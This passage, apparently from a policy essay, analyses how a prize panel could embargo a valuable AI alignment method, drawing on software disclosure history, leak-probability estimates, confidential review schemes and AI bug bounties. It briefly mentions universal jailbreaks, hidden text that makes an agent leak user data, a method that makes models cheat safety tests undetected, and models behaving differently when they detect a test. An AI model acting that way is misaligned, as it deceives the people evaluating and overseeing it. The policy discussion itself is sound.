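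Automation should also help the recipients finish sooner. Anthropic justifies its shorter deadlines partly on the grounds that models can now help write fixes. AI systems could similarly adapt the robustness method to a developer's code and run the small-scale tests. They can do less to shorten a large training run, which takes weeks or months, so a panel can't keep cutting an embargo on a training method in step with software deadlines.

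### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried a longer delay in 2019 because it thought its language model GPT-2 might help people produce fake news and spam. In February it published a paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

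In August, before the full release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own model of the same size. They estimated that reproducing it would take about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could be because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because the model was never as dangerous as OpenAI feared. It is hard to tell which without a comparable model that was released all at once.

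GPT-2 is only a partial guide to how long a prize-winning method would stay secret. OpenAI had already described how the model worked and withheld the full model, so outsiders knew roughly what to build. A panel that embargoed the robustness method would withhold the description, which should make the work harder to repeat. OpenAI's planned review is a more useful precedent. The company set a date for reconsidering its decision and looked for signs of misuse during the stages in between, although it never committed to releasing the full model by a particular day.

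### Choosing how the embargo ends

A fixed date is the easiest rule to run. Project Zero used to contact a software maker several times about a single flaw to agree on whether it was fixed, and Silvanovich writes that this negotiation was becoming unmanageable. The team will still track fixes, but they will no longer affect the publication date. For a prize, though, a date chosen in March could fall a week before an important training run, or months after the recipients have stopped doing anything useful with the research.

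An embargo that ends only when every recipient has adopted the method may never end. Two groups that handle Linux security flaws start the clock at different points. The kernel security team starts it for its occasional embargoes when a fix is available, according to a 2023 documentation change archived by Patchew. The mailing list for Linux distributions starts it with the first message, whether or not there is a fix. A prize panel has more reason to follow the list's rule, because the developers who receive the research benefit from delay.

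The panel could reverse that incentive by making adoption a condition for more time. Project Zero's old rule was somewhat similar. If a vendor had a patch by day 83, the details stayed private until day 113, but if it had no patch and no extension, they became public on day 90.

Publicly visible events are safer triggers. The Linux list's embargo lapses once others publish the substance of the flaw, and Project Zero may publish a flaw if its details are already public. A prize panel should do the same. It could also end the embargo when an open-weight model reaches a chosen benchmark score, set low enough that excluded developers would get the method before they matched the recipients' March models. Recipients can't postpone that event by staying silent, though the panel would have to choose a benchmark that developers can't easily game. Unannounced rediscovery remains a problem under all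 of these rules because the panel won't know it has happened.

Renewable terms let the panel respond to what it learns, but they need a maximum total length, or a series of short extensions can become a restricted release. Extensions can stay rare: Project Zero granted them in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Under one of the longest, processor makers had 216 days to address Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the chips themselves. But Project Zero handles hundreds of ordinary cases for every exception, while a panel with a single billion-dollar result could easily convince itself that its case is special.

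For the robustness method, a three-month embargo that the panel can renew once would probably be better than a flat six months. The panel would publish on 1 June unless at least one recipient had begun a large training run with the method, shared safety results with the institute and explained what three more months would add. It would publish by 1 September at the latest, and earlier if the method became public. At *r* = 0.1, recipients would lose less than two months of expected exclusivity by giving up the second three months. Excluded developers that are seven months behind would get the paper in time to use it, although those only three months behind still wouldn't.

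The panel also has to decide what to announce in March. Since July 2025 Project Zero has told the public about each new flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker. It announces the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline so that companies further down the supply chain know to expect a fix, but it gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* was still listing new reports in November 2026, including several to Apple with a deadline of 28 January.

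Willis argues that such a notice doesn't help attackers, because everyone already assumes that complicated software has flaws. A prize announcement is riskier, since competitors learn from it that a solution exists. The panel could limit its March notice to the date of the decision, the number of results on hold and the latest publication date, and wait until June to name the problem. This would be difficult if the prize were for a single famous problem, because the notice alone would reveal that someone had solved it.

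## Leaks and what to do about them

The decay model combines leaks and independent rediscovery into a single monthly risk. A release panel can't stop an outsider from finding the robustness method, but it can make leaks less likely and decide in advance how to respond to one.

### How a method gets out

Someone with access may leak the method on purpose. An engineer who thinks alignment research belongs to everyone would post it online, and the panel would probably hear within hours. One who wants money or a better job would tell a single competitor, and the panel might never find out. Theft can also go unnoticed, since a thief takes a copy and leaves the original. Vetting covers the recipients' security, but the method is also on the winning team's laptops and in the judges' email accounts before the panel has decided anything.

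Staff who change employers take the method with them even if they take no files. California, where several frontier developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids engineers from handing over the method, but it would be very hard to prove that a new team chose an experiment because of something an engineer knew from a previous job.

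Recipients can also reveal the method by using it. When one company's model suddenly becomes much harder to fool, its rivals will look for the reason, and they may find it in a paper the company carelessly published. The prize announcement is also a leak, because it confirms that a solution exists. If it names the winners, rivals can look for clues in their earlier papers.

A company can keep a file on one machine, record who opens it and delete it later. It can't do this with an idea, which may be short enough to pass on in a brief phone call. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) recounts how the security researcher Dan Kaminsky phoned Paul Vixie about a flaw that affected most of the internet. Kaminsky explained it in 20 seconds and answered Vixie's objections in another 20. Vixie then told him never to repeat it on an insecure mobile phone. The code for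 the robustness method might run to thousands of lines, but a rival's researchers may need only a sentence about what to change.

If AI systems can read the file that describes the method, the file is almost as hard to contain as the idea. A coding assistant that searches all of a developer's documents might suggest the method to an engineer who isn't on the approved list. If the developer trains its next model on internal code and conversations, that model could learn the method and describe it to customers. A judge who pastes the winning paper into a commercial chatbot sends it to the company that runs the chatbot. The contract should therefore list the people and AI systems that may read the method. It should also forbid anyone to use material about the method as training data, except for the model the recipient is using the method to train.

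### The number of people who know

Five developers and a safety institute could easily need 200 people between them to test the method and train models with it. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. For *n* people who each have a probability *p* of leaking, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People who know | 0.1% each | 0.5% each | 1% each |
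|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

An 18% chance of a leak over a six-month embargo equals a monthly rate of about 0.03. This is a third of the illustrative rate of 0.1 used earlier, and it doesn't include rediscovery. Conjecture, an AI alignment company, did a similar calculation for a staff of 30. If each person is 99% likely to keep every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. If each is 90% likely to, the chance is 4%.

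People don't leak independently, because colleagues share a chat system, a manager and sometimes a grievance. Suppose nine embargoes in ten are calm and each person's chance of leaking is 0.05%, while in the tenth a bitter dispute over AI safety raises it to 0.55%. The average is still 0.1%. The overall chance of a leak falls slightly, from 18% to 15%, but during the dispute it is 67%. A panel that relied on the 18% figure would overestimate the risk in most embargoes and greatly underestimate it during a dispute.

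The 0.1% probably also rises as the list grows. A person may feel safer leaking when 199 others could have done it, and each extra company that receives the paper has managers who may decide not to follow the rules. Cutting the list from 200 people to 100 could therefore more than halve the risk of a leak.

### Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

The flaw Kaminsky found was in the design of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Many companies therefore had to fix their products together. *DNS an example of ecosystem partnerships* (O'Connor, 2008) describes how Kaminsky and a Microsoft manager called a meeting at the company's campus just after a security conference, when the right experts could most easily attend.

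Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, gives the dates from the records of CERT, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon:

| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | CERT's first contact about the flaw |
| 31 March | Meeting at Microsoft |
| 8 July | Companies release their patches together |
| 21 July | Details become public |
| 23 July | First public attack software |
| 30 July | First confirmed attacks |

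After the meeting, CERT contacted about 150 software vendors. It first sent a survey that gave no details, then a full technical message. As far as anyone knows, nothing leaked in the 14 weeks before the patches came out. One success is encouraging but limited evidence. If all 150 vendors had received the details and each had a 1% chance of leaking them, there would still have been a 22% chance of no leak.

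The trouble started with the announcement, when Kaminsky asked researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days so that companies could install the patch before he explained the flaw at a conference on 6 August. MIT Technology Review reports that administrators complained they couldn't judge a disruptive patch without the details, and that some well-known researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Kaminsky briefed two of the sceptics by telephone and convinced them. One was Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano.

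The German researcher Halvar Flake refused to stay quiet and published a guess on 21 July 2008 in *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008). He had been reading an introductory text for a few minutes every other evening, and he expected experts to laugh at his guess. Matasano then posted confirmation that he was right, according to eWeek. The firm soon took the post down and Ptacek apologised, but copies were already circulating.

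Flake had argued that silence doesn't gain time, because it hides how long a capable attacker needs to find the flaw. If an attacker needs only a few days, a promise of 30 days gives people false confidence. Kaminsky's own slides partly support Flake, reporting that the first person to work out the flaw took about two days (Kaminsky 2008, *Black Ops 2008*). Yet the silence seems to have gained some time, since in Faber's timeline attacks began only after the details were public. Faber concludes that the long private period added minimal risk and that the early disclosure led to attacks before patching was complete.

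A very large prize would put the panel under similar pressure. People would ask whether the winner deserved a billion dollars, and the panel might brief a few prominent doubters to reassure them. Each briefing adds someone who can confirm an outsider's guess. Kaminsky, however, said in CNET News' *The man who changed Internet security* (2008) that he should have told more people. That makes sense for a security flaw, because sceptical administrators may not install the patch. A prize panel doesn't need the doubters to do anything, so it doesn't need to brief them.

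### The KRACK Wi-Fi flaw, 2017

Mathy Vanhoef discovered KRACK, a flaw in the standard that protects most Wi-Fi connections, and gives his account in Vanhoef and Piessens (2017). Around 14 July he told the makers of products he had tested, and on 15 July he told OpenBSD, a free operating system. The tentative embargo ran to about the end of August. Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's leader, objected that holding back a finished fix for a month discourages the volunteers who write fixes. As a compromise, Vanhoef let OpenBSD release its patch without explaining what it was for.

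Vanhoef then realised how many products had the flaw and asked CERT/CC to help. CERT/CC notified vendors widely on 28 August, and the embargo grew longer. OpenBSD released its silent patch two days later. The public announcement came on 16 October, the date on CERT/CC's *Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) handshake traffic can be manipulated* (2017). Anyone could therefore study OpenBSD's patch for nearly seven weeks while most users of other systems didn't know they were at risk.

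Vanhoef and OpenBSD disagree about whether this was wrong. Vanhoef regrets the compromise because others might have rediscovered the flaw from the patch, and he will now notify OpenBSD closer to the end of an embargo. The OpenBSD developer Stefan Sperling, quoted in isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling*, said the project kept to its original agreement and had Vanhoef's consent. He also objected that OpenBSD didn't know who else knew about the flaw. He assumed that such information spreads quickly, and thought a longer embargo left users exposed to insiders at unnamed organisations.

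Both complaints apply to a prize. If the panel invites another ten recipients in month three and extends the embargo for them, the original five have grounds to say the terms have changed. The panel should state the embargo's maximum length and the maximum number of recipients before anyone signs, and tell each recipient who the others are.

### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–2018

The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most computers, lasted much longer. Project Zero reported them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Large cloud companies and makers of major operating systems joined the embargo over the following months, and the group agreed to go public on 9 January 2018.

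The secret came out because part of the repair work was public. Linux developers work in the open, and outsiders noticed them hurrying through an unusually large change with little explanation. In late December an AMD engineer posted a note on why AMD's chips didn't need the change, which was a strong clue. The technology site The Register reported a serious processor flaw on 2 January. Google published the next day, six days early, citing press reports and growing speculation. Other research teams had independently found the flaws during the embargo.

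Many organisations learned about the Meltdown and Spectre chip flaws only when the public did, including OpenBSD, smaller cloud companies with customers to protect, and the US government's computer emergency team. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed the team because it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. When the chip makers decided who could help with a fix, they left out people who would have to deal with the consequences. A prize panel could make the same mistake by giving the method to developers but not to the institutes that will have to test the resulting models.

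In all three cases, the weak point was an announcement or a fix that outsiders could see. A prize panel can say very little at first, but it will have less control over what outsiders notice once recipients start using the robustness method.

### When the gatekeeper profits from a leak

*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) models a company that has its own reason to leak. An honest researcher and a hacker look for the same software flaw. The company pays the researcher for a report and sells early warning to subscribers, as the security firm iDefense did at the time. Software users, who would lose different amounts in an attack, decide whether to subscribe. The company sets the reward and the subscription fee first, and the others then respond.

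If the intermediary handles the report responsibly, a subscription helps only when the hacker would have found the same flaw later. If the intermediary leaks the flaw once its subscribers are safe, the hacker can attack everyone else, so a subscription protects against every flaw the researcher reports. Suppose the researcher has a 40% chance of finding the flaw and the hacker independently has a 20% chance. Both would find it 8% of the time, with the researcher first in half of those cases, so without a leak a subscription has a 4% chance of preventing an attack. With a leak, the chance is 36%, because the subscription helps whenever the researcher finds the flaw before the hacker does, even if the hacker would never have found it.

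In Kannan and Telang's formulas, the intermediary's most profitable fee is proportional to that probability. In this example, leaking makes that fee nine times as high if nobody changes how hard they search. At that fee, only the third of users with the most to lose subscribe, and the rest are open to attack.

Kannan and Telang use a model to compare this market with a public body that pays nothing for reports and warns everyone for free. In their model, users almost always lose more under the market. This can be true even if no researcher would report a flaw without payment, so that the public body does nothing. Banning leaks improves the market, but even then it does better than the public body only when few people would report flaws voluntarily. The best arrangement they consider is a public body that pays researchers and still warns everyone, because a paid researcher searches harder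 and leaves the hacker less to gain from searching. They chose the equations partly to keep the model solvable, and they had no data to test it.

How well this fits a prize depends on the result. If the winning entry is a way of making any model cheat its safety tests undetected, a panel that sold early warning of it would benefit from a leak, as the intermediary does, because developers that hadn't paid would be exposed. With the robustness method, a leak would instead give excluded developers for free what the recipients had paid for, so a panel that charged for access would want to keep it secret. But the recipients might be tempted to recover their fee by reselling the method, which Kannan and Telang assume subscribers don't do. The simplest precaution is for the funder to pay the winner and charge recipients nothing.

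### Conjecture's secret, private and public levels

Conjecture wrote its policy for research that could speed up AI progress. It has three levels:

- Secret information goes only to people named on a written list, who can be outside the company.
- Private information goes to named groups, such as Conjecture and one other organisation. Conjecture advises its staff to use this level sparingly because the boundaries are vague.
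- Public information can go to anyone, and staff should assume that they can never take it back.

Each secret or private project at Conjecture has a document listing who knows about it and what they may say to others. One coordinator has access to every project. Conjecture tries to restrict whole projects and code repositories rather than single ideas, which are hard to track. It also counts some hints as leaks. For example, staff may not reveal that the company is interested in a published technique for faster training, since that would draw attention to the technique.

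Under the policy, anyone can ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. But publishing a private project requires the agreement of everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. A prize panel shouldn't copy the publication rule, because if every recipient had to agree, one company still profiting from the robustness method could keep it secret indefinitely.

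Conjecture designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks rather than espionage, and much of its advice is about everyday behaviour. Staff should speak instead of writing where they can, remember that shared documents keep their editing history, and avoid using secrets to impress romantic partners. Conjecture also thinks that stressed or isolated people are more likely to talk, so it considers giving staff some work they can discuss openly. A recipient could also give its engineers work of this kind, but it can't run a training project without writing things down.

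A panel could require each recipient to keep a list like Conjecture's and appoint a coordinator. Conjecture's coordinator also judges breaches, but a recipient's shouldn't, because the recipient would then be deciding whether it had broken its own contract. Conjecture concedes that trust between organisations rests mostly on the threat of a ruined reputation, which works because the alignment field is small. That threat may be less of a deterrent to a large company that expects the method to halve its data needs.

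### A leak plan

Suppose a description of the robustness method appears on a forum on 10 May, three weeks before the panel is due to publish or renew the embargo. The panel should already have someone watching forums, code repositories and new papers. Recipients should have to report a suspected leak within a day, even if they caused it. Conjecture is lenient about honest mistakes so that people report them quickly, and a contract could reduce the penalty for the same reason.

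The panel must then decide whether the description is good enough to end the embargo. A reasonable test is whether a competent team could reproduce the method from what is public. A rumour or a vague guess would fail this test, and nobody with access to the embargoed work should confirm or correct one. Once a description passes the test, withdrawing the post achieves little.

The panel should then publish the full method to everyone within hours, from a package it prepared before 1 March. The leak may describe the data saving but leave out the steps that make models robust. Delay would favour developers that follow such forums closely over independent researchers who miss the post. Immediate publication also makes a stolen copy less valuable, since a buyer may have it to itself for only a few days. The drawback is that anyone who dislikes the embargo can end it by posting the method, but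 in practice they could do so under any rule.

A leak to a single competitor is harder to handle. Publishing the method would give it to every other trailing developer, but staying silent would let the competitor use it without any safety conditions. The panel could offer to make the competitor a recipient on the usual terms. This would reward it for obtaining the method improperly, so the offer makes sense only if the panel believes publication would do serious harm.

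All recipients should get the same notice at the same time, shortly before publication. It should say what has leaked and that recipients no longer have to keep it secret. Their other promises should stay in force. If the whole contract ended when the secrecy did, a recipient that had agreed not to use the data saving to train a larger model could escape that promise by leaking.

### Penalties when nobody knows who did it

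If the panel can identify the company that leaked a result, it can treat the leak like any other breach of contract. It can also, without going to court, send that company the next result later than everyone else, as Vanhoef decided to do with OpenBSD. Matasano was easy to identify because it had posted the leak on its own blog.

Often the panel won't know whether there was a leak. In 2018, while other companies were keeping a different processor flaw secret, de Raadt described it in a public talk. Colin Percival, a former security officer of the FreeBSD operating system, wrote a working attack within a couple of hours. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, the OpenBSD developers weren't part of that embargo and said they had found the flaw themselves. Percival believed someone had leaked it to de Raadt. An AI developer that unexpectedly had the robustness method could also say it had found the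 method itself, and that might be true.

The panel could mark each recipient's copy with small differences in wording. This would identify someone who posted the document but not someone who explained the method in conversation. A larger fine doesn't easily make up for a low chance of detection. If a company expects to gain $50 million from a leak and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $500 million to make the leak unprofitable. Few companies would sign a contract with that fine, particularly if a court might mistake rediscovery for a leak.

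Another option is to make every recipient pay a deposit, which they all lose if the method gets out. Each recipient would then have a reason to watch its own staff, but one careless company, or an outsider who discovered the method independently, could cost everyone their deposits. Recipients would also have a reason to hide early signs of a leak.

Penalising things the panel can check is more practical. An assessor can find out whether a recipient failed to update its access list, let an unapproved AI system read the method, or didn't report that an engineer with access had left for a rival. The panel can fine a company for any of these without proving that it caused a leak. An engineer who follows every rule the panel can check but tells a friend about the method will usually go unpunished, so the panel should choose an embargo length that it could justify even if the method leaked this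 way.

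## Judging and paying for a result that is not public

An organiser that publishes winning entries gets a lot of checking for free, because anyone can read the paper, run the code and post an objection. If entries are secret, the organiser has to find people to do this work, pay them and trust them.

### Filing an entry

Suppose the university team submits the robustness method on 1 October. The entry rules forbid posting the work, so the team can't put a draft online for comments or ask at a conference whether anyone has tried the idea. Another team may have spent the same year on the same method without either team knowing about the other.

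Delaney thinks prizes cause this problem even without secrecy rules, because competing teams have a reason to hide early results, failed experiments and useful tools from each other. He proposes paying smaller prizes for partial results if the finders share them. That works less well under an embargo. If a partial result hints at the data saving, the organiser can share it only with entrants who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and each of them could leak it.

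The team will also want proof that it had the method in October. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 can provide this. It turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make two files with the same string. The team would use it as follows:

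1. It puts the paper, the code and its members' names into a file, *m*, and picks a long random number, *r*.
2. It joins them together, computes *c* = SHA-256(*r*, *m*) and posts *c* somewhere that reliably records the date.
3. When the panel publishes the method, the team releases *r* and *m*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the answer is *c*.

The random number stops a rival from working out the contents by hashing guesses until one matches. The names stop someone else from claiming the hash. But a hash only proves that the file existed by a certain date, not that the method works or that the team invented it. A cheat could also post hashes of a thousand guesses and reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so the organiser should register a single hash for each entry.

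Recipients could use hashes too. If developers post hashes of their research notes before they receive the method, any that already had the same idea can later show this to the panel. This would settle some disputes over whether a company found a result independently or took it.

### Fewer readers and more mistakes

The greatest drawback of secrecy is that fewer people look for errors. Suppose the robustness method has a serious flaw, and each judge who reads the entry closely has a 10% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of seven judges notices it is 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). If 200 other researchers then read the published paper less carefully, with a 2% chance each, the chance that somebody notices rises to 99%. These numbers are invented, and the combined chances are too optimistic because people with similar training tend to miss the same things.

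On the same numbers, adding 30 careful reviewers would raise the chance of catching the flaw before the award from 52% to 98%. If each reviewer has a 0.1% chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, together they add about 3 percentage points to the risk of a leak. The panel should therefore be much more willing to add reviewers than recipients, if it can find 30 qualified reviewers.

A small group can be enough to check a proof. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, one of the six referees checking the unpublished manuscript found a serious gap, which Wiles and a former student took about a year to repair. A training method is harder to check, because a judge can read all the code and still not know how the method will affect a much larger model.

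A flaw that gets past the judges could also do more damage under an embargo. Five developers might apply the method to the most capable models at the same time, while the people most likely to warn them can't read it. A recipient's engineers may well find the flaw, but the company could keep quiet and let its rivals go on using the method. The contract should require recipients to report any serious fault to the panel within days, and the panel should tell the other recipients.

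Judges will have less time for close reading if they must first get through hundreds of poor entries. Bug bounty programs, which reward people for finding software flaws, already have this problem. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes how GitHub split its program into a public part and a private one. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the open-source project curl ended its rewards in January 2026 after receiving too many unreliable reports, some written with AI. A prize organiser could reject any entry that doesn't include a program that reruns its main result.

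Delaney hopes advanced AI will eventually do some of the judging. To keep the entries secret, the panel would need to run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### The NeurIPS proposal

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a way to review evidence that is too dangerous to publish. NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences. The proposal concerns papers claiming that a very capable model is safe enough, for example because it can't give much help to someone making a biological weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that these claims matter most and are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, several outside bodies tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but Anthropic has kept key parts of the model's risk report redacted.

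Under their scheme, authors list each safety claim and assign it to one of three tiers:

- **Public.** The authors release everything that others need to rerun the test, and the claim gets full weight.
- **Controlled.** The authors show the material to a confidential panel, which publishes a statement on whether it supports the claim. The claim then has strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted.** Even confidential reviewers can't see the material. The authors may mention the finding as background, but they can't use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

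Public disclosure is the default, and reviewers can challenge the authors' choice of tier. The restricted tier keeps much more secret than the restricted release described earlier, in which approved recipients can read the whole result.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a qualified outsider can examine material that nobody should publish, as medical ethics boards do with patients' records and reviewers do with classified research. If no outsider can examine it, they say, the claim should be weaker. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a full exemption from review on the grounds that sharing the most sensitive tests would create the danger they test for. But outside review doesn't replace the 200 readers, which is presumably why the controlled tier supports only a qualified claim.

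The confidential panel would have five to seven members, mostly academics and safety-institute staff. Members would step aside if they had written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years or received money from an author's organisation in the past two. They would read the material on a secure system that logs access and forbids local copies. The institution running that system would know who the authors were, but would remove their names before the panel saw anything.

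In an invented example, the panel accepts that a model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 test prompts. It also reports that the automated grader's grades differed from people's on about 8% of a sample, and that nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it detected the test. A prize panel could publish a similar statement with each award, so that people who can't read the robustness method would at least learn how large the test models were and what the judges couldn't confirm.

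Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that assessing each paper would take 40 to 60 hours, or about 6 to 12 hours per member. This might be enough to decide whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, but it is very little for a $10 million award. They limit their pilot to five papers a year and present no trial of the scheme.

If a prize adopted the same tiers, an entrant that refused to show the judges its training code couldn't win. The university team could win under the controlled tier, with the caveat that its evidence came from small models.

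### Replicating a secret result

To remove that proviso, the panel planned to pay one developer to test the method on a larger model. This developer may have an interest in reporting a large data saving, because the panel would then embargo the method, and if the developer is also a recipient, most of its competitors wouldn't get it for months. The panel should therefore use a developer that has agreed not to be a recipient, or have a safety institute check the training logs. An academic group could also repeat the small experiments from the written description, without help from the winners. If the group can't, the description is probably missing something that the recipients will also need.

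Once the panel is satisfied, it has to announce an award for work that most people can't yet assess. Recipients of the early release get the method on 1 March, but outside researchers can't look for mistakes until the paper appears in June or September. By then the winner may have been paid in full, unless the contract holds back part of the prize.

### What bug bounties pay for

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products, are the closest working example of a reward for a safety finding that only a developer may see. Their use for AI safety flaws is recent. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported in August 2024 that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot answers.

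At that time Anthropic was offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of questions. It offered up to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* and now offers $35,000. Applicants have to be accepted, and Anthropic judges their reports by its own criteria. OpenAI (2026) runs a similar private programme for biological risks and doubled the reward to $50,000 in July.

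OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers problems such as hidden text that makes an AI agent leak a user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks don't qualify. Security flaws in ordinary software can earn much more. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the basic reward is up to $100,000, with a bonus for a reliable demonstration of the flaw.

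The confidentiality terms also depend on the kind of flaw:

| Programme | What qualifies | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | That the programme exists and that they take part in it |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Nothing about the findings, on the terms it used for GPT-5.5 |
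| Anthropic, security | Reproducible flaws in its code and infrastructure | The flaw, once Anthropic confirms in writing |
| OpenAI, security | Flaws in its software and services | The flaw, on a date agreed after a fix |

The confidentiality agreements for OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered every prompt, model response, finding and message. For security flaws, OpenAI (2025) instead promises to work out a publication date with the finder once there is a fix, and to credit them by name or alias if they ask. In its security policy, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but they have to wait for its written confirmation, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it.

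An older version of OpenAI's security rules gives a likely reason for the difference. The rules aimed to let people who found security flaws publish them within 90 days, but excluded model-safety problems because they aren't "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". There is no clear point at which a jailbreak has been fixed, so there is no natural date for publishing it, and the companies' terms don't set one. An alignment method also has no natural publication date, so a prize contract needs to specify a calendar date.

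Bounties are a poor guide to judging prize entries. OpenAI can check whether a jailbreak gets its model to answer all five test questions, but no comparable test shows whether a training method will keep a future model honest. The company that pays a bounty also decides whether a report qualifies, and it benefits from the report. Anthropic's model-safety terms let it publish what participants submit, but participants need Anthropic's consent to publish their own submissions. A prize contract should forbid developers that receive a method from publishing it as their own.

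These agreements can also stop a finder from warning other companies. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on a competitor's. Anthropic's model-safety terms bar the finder from telling the competitor without permission, but its security policy lets researchers report similar flaws to other organisations.

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose three changes to how AI flaws are reported. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. A prize could use similar infrastructure to send its result to all five developers on the same day and on the same terms. But developers want to hear about flaws in their own products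 whether or not their rivals hear too, whereas a method that halves data needs is worth more to a developer if no one else has it.

### What the winner gives up

Delaney points out that the reputational boost from a prize can attract far more effort than the money alone, and for the same reason he considers public prizes a poor fit for sensitive areas. Naming the university team in March would give competitors a clue to the method, but waiting until June would delay the team's credit by three months.

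Delaying publication is harder on junior members. A doctoral student applying for jobs may have nothing else to show for three years of work, while a professor with a share of $10 million can wait. The panel could write confidential letters to employers confirming what the student did, though a hiring committee may give less weight to a paper it can't read. The university may also object, since many universities refuse contracts that let an outsider block publication. In the United States, a project that accepts such a restriction can lose the exemption from export controls that covers research intended for open publication.

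Patents don't fit well with an embargo, because inventors get exclusive rights in return for describing the invention publicly. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing. A six-month embargo would be over by then, but publication would end a restricted release. In Europe, inventors usually have to file before publishing, so the team would have to apply before the embargo ended. A patent would also let the winners charge developers for making their models safer. If the contract allows a patent at all, it should require a free licence for everyone who uses the method for safety.

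Researchers can avoid these rules by not entering, so the prize has to compete with immediate publication and with offers from frontier developers. Someone who thinks alignment research should be open can post the method and forgo the money, which is a small sacrifice if the prize is $5,000 and a very large one if it is $10 million. If the method would save a frontier developer $50 million, the developer could hire the team for more than the prize and then share the method with nobody.

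Researchers will be more willing to enter if the contract guarantees that they may publish after six months, whatever the panel decides. The panel would then have to give up the option of restricted release. Losing entrants should be free to publish as soon as the judging ends. If one of them has found nearly the same method as the winner, the organiser could offer them a share of the prize for accepting the same embargo.

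### Paying $10 million in instalments

Suppose the funder pays $2 million when the judges accept the method in December, $5 million when an independent team replicates it in February and $3 million when the panel publishes it in June. A sound method has a 90% chance of passing replication, while a flawed one that the judges wrongly accepted has a 20% chance. If replication fails, the winner gets neither of the later payments.

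With a sound method, the winner can expect 2 + 0.9 × (5 + 3) = $9.2 million on average. With a flawed one, the figure is 2 + 0.2 × (5 + 3) = $3.6 million. The next table compares this schedule with two others, using the same invented probabilities:

| Paid at acceptance, replication and publication | Expected payment, sound method | Expected payment, flawed method | Lost by breaking the embargo in March |
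|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $10m, $0, $0 | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| $2m, $5m, $3m | $9.2m | $3.6m | $3m |
| $0, $2m, $8m | $9.0m | $2.0m | $8m |

Paying the whole prize at acceptance encourages people to enter because they get the money quickly, but it also rewards work that only looks convincing to the judges. The replication payment gives the team a reason to test its own method thoroughly and write instructions that strangers can follow. If the panel hasn't finished the replication by an agreed date, the team should receive this payment by default. Otherwise, a developer could cost the team $5 million by cancelling a test. The replicators should get the same fee whether they succeed or fail.

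The publication payment gives the winners a reason to keep quiet during the embargo and to prepare a clear paper and usable code. On the table's figures, the last schedule best deters flawed entries and early publication, with little loss to an honest winner. But that winner gets nothing in December and waits until June for 80% of the money. Delaney warns that innovators may be too poor or too cautious to work for a distant prize, and suggests combining prizes with grants paid in advance. A team that runs out of money before June might accept a developer's job offer.

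A large final payment can also encourage the winner to hide mistakes. If the team finds a serious flaw in April and would lose $8 million by reporting it, the team may say nothing while five developers train models with the method. Under the contract, a winner who reports a flaw should still receive the final instalment, and only one who conceals a flaw should lose it. Such rules are hard to enforce, which is one reason to prefer the middle schedule, where less money is at stake.

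The winner can't control when the panel publishes, so the last payment should fall due on 1 June even if the panel extends the embargo. The funder could add $100,000 for each extra month, which would compensate the winner and make the panel consider whether the delay is worth the money. This monthly payment has to stay small, or entrants will exaggerate how dangerous their results are. If somebody else leaks the method in May, the winner should still get the full $3 million.

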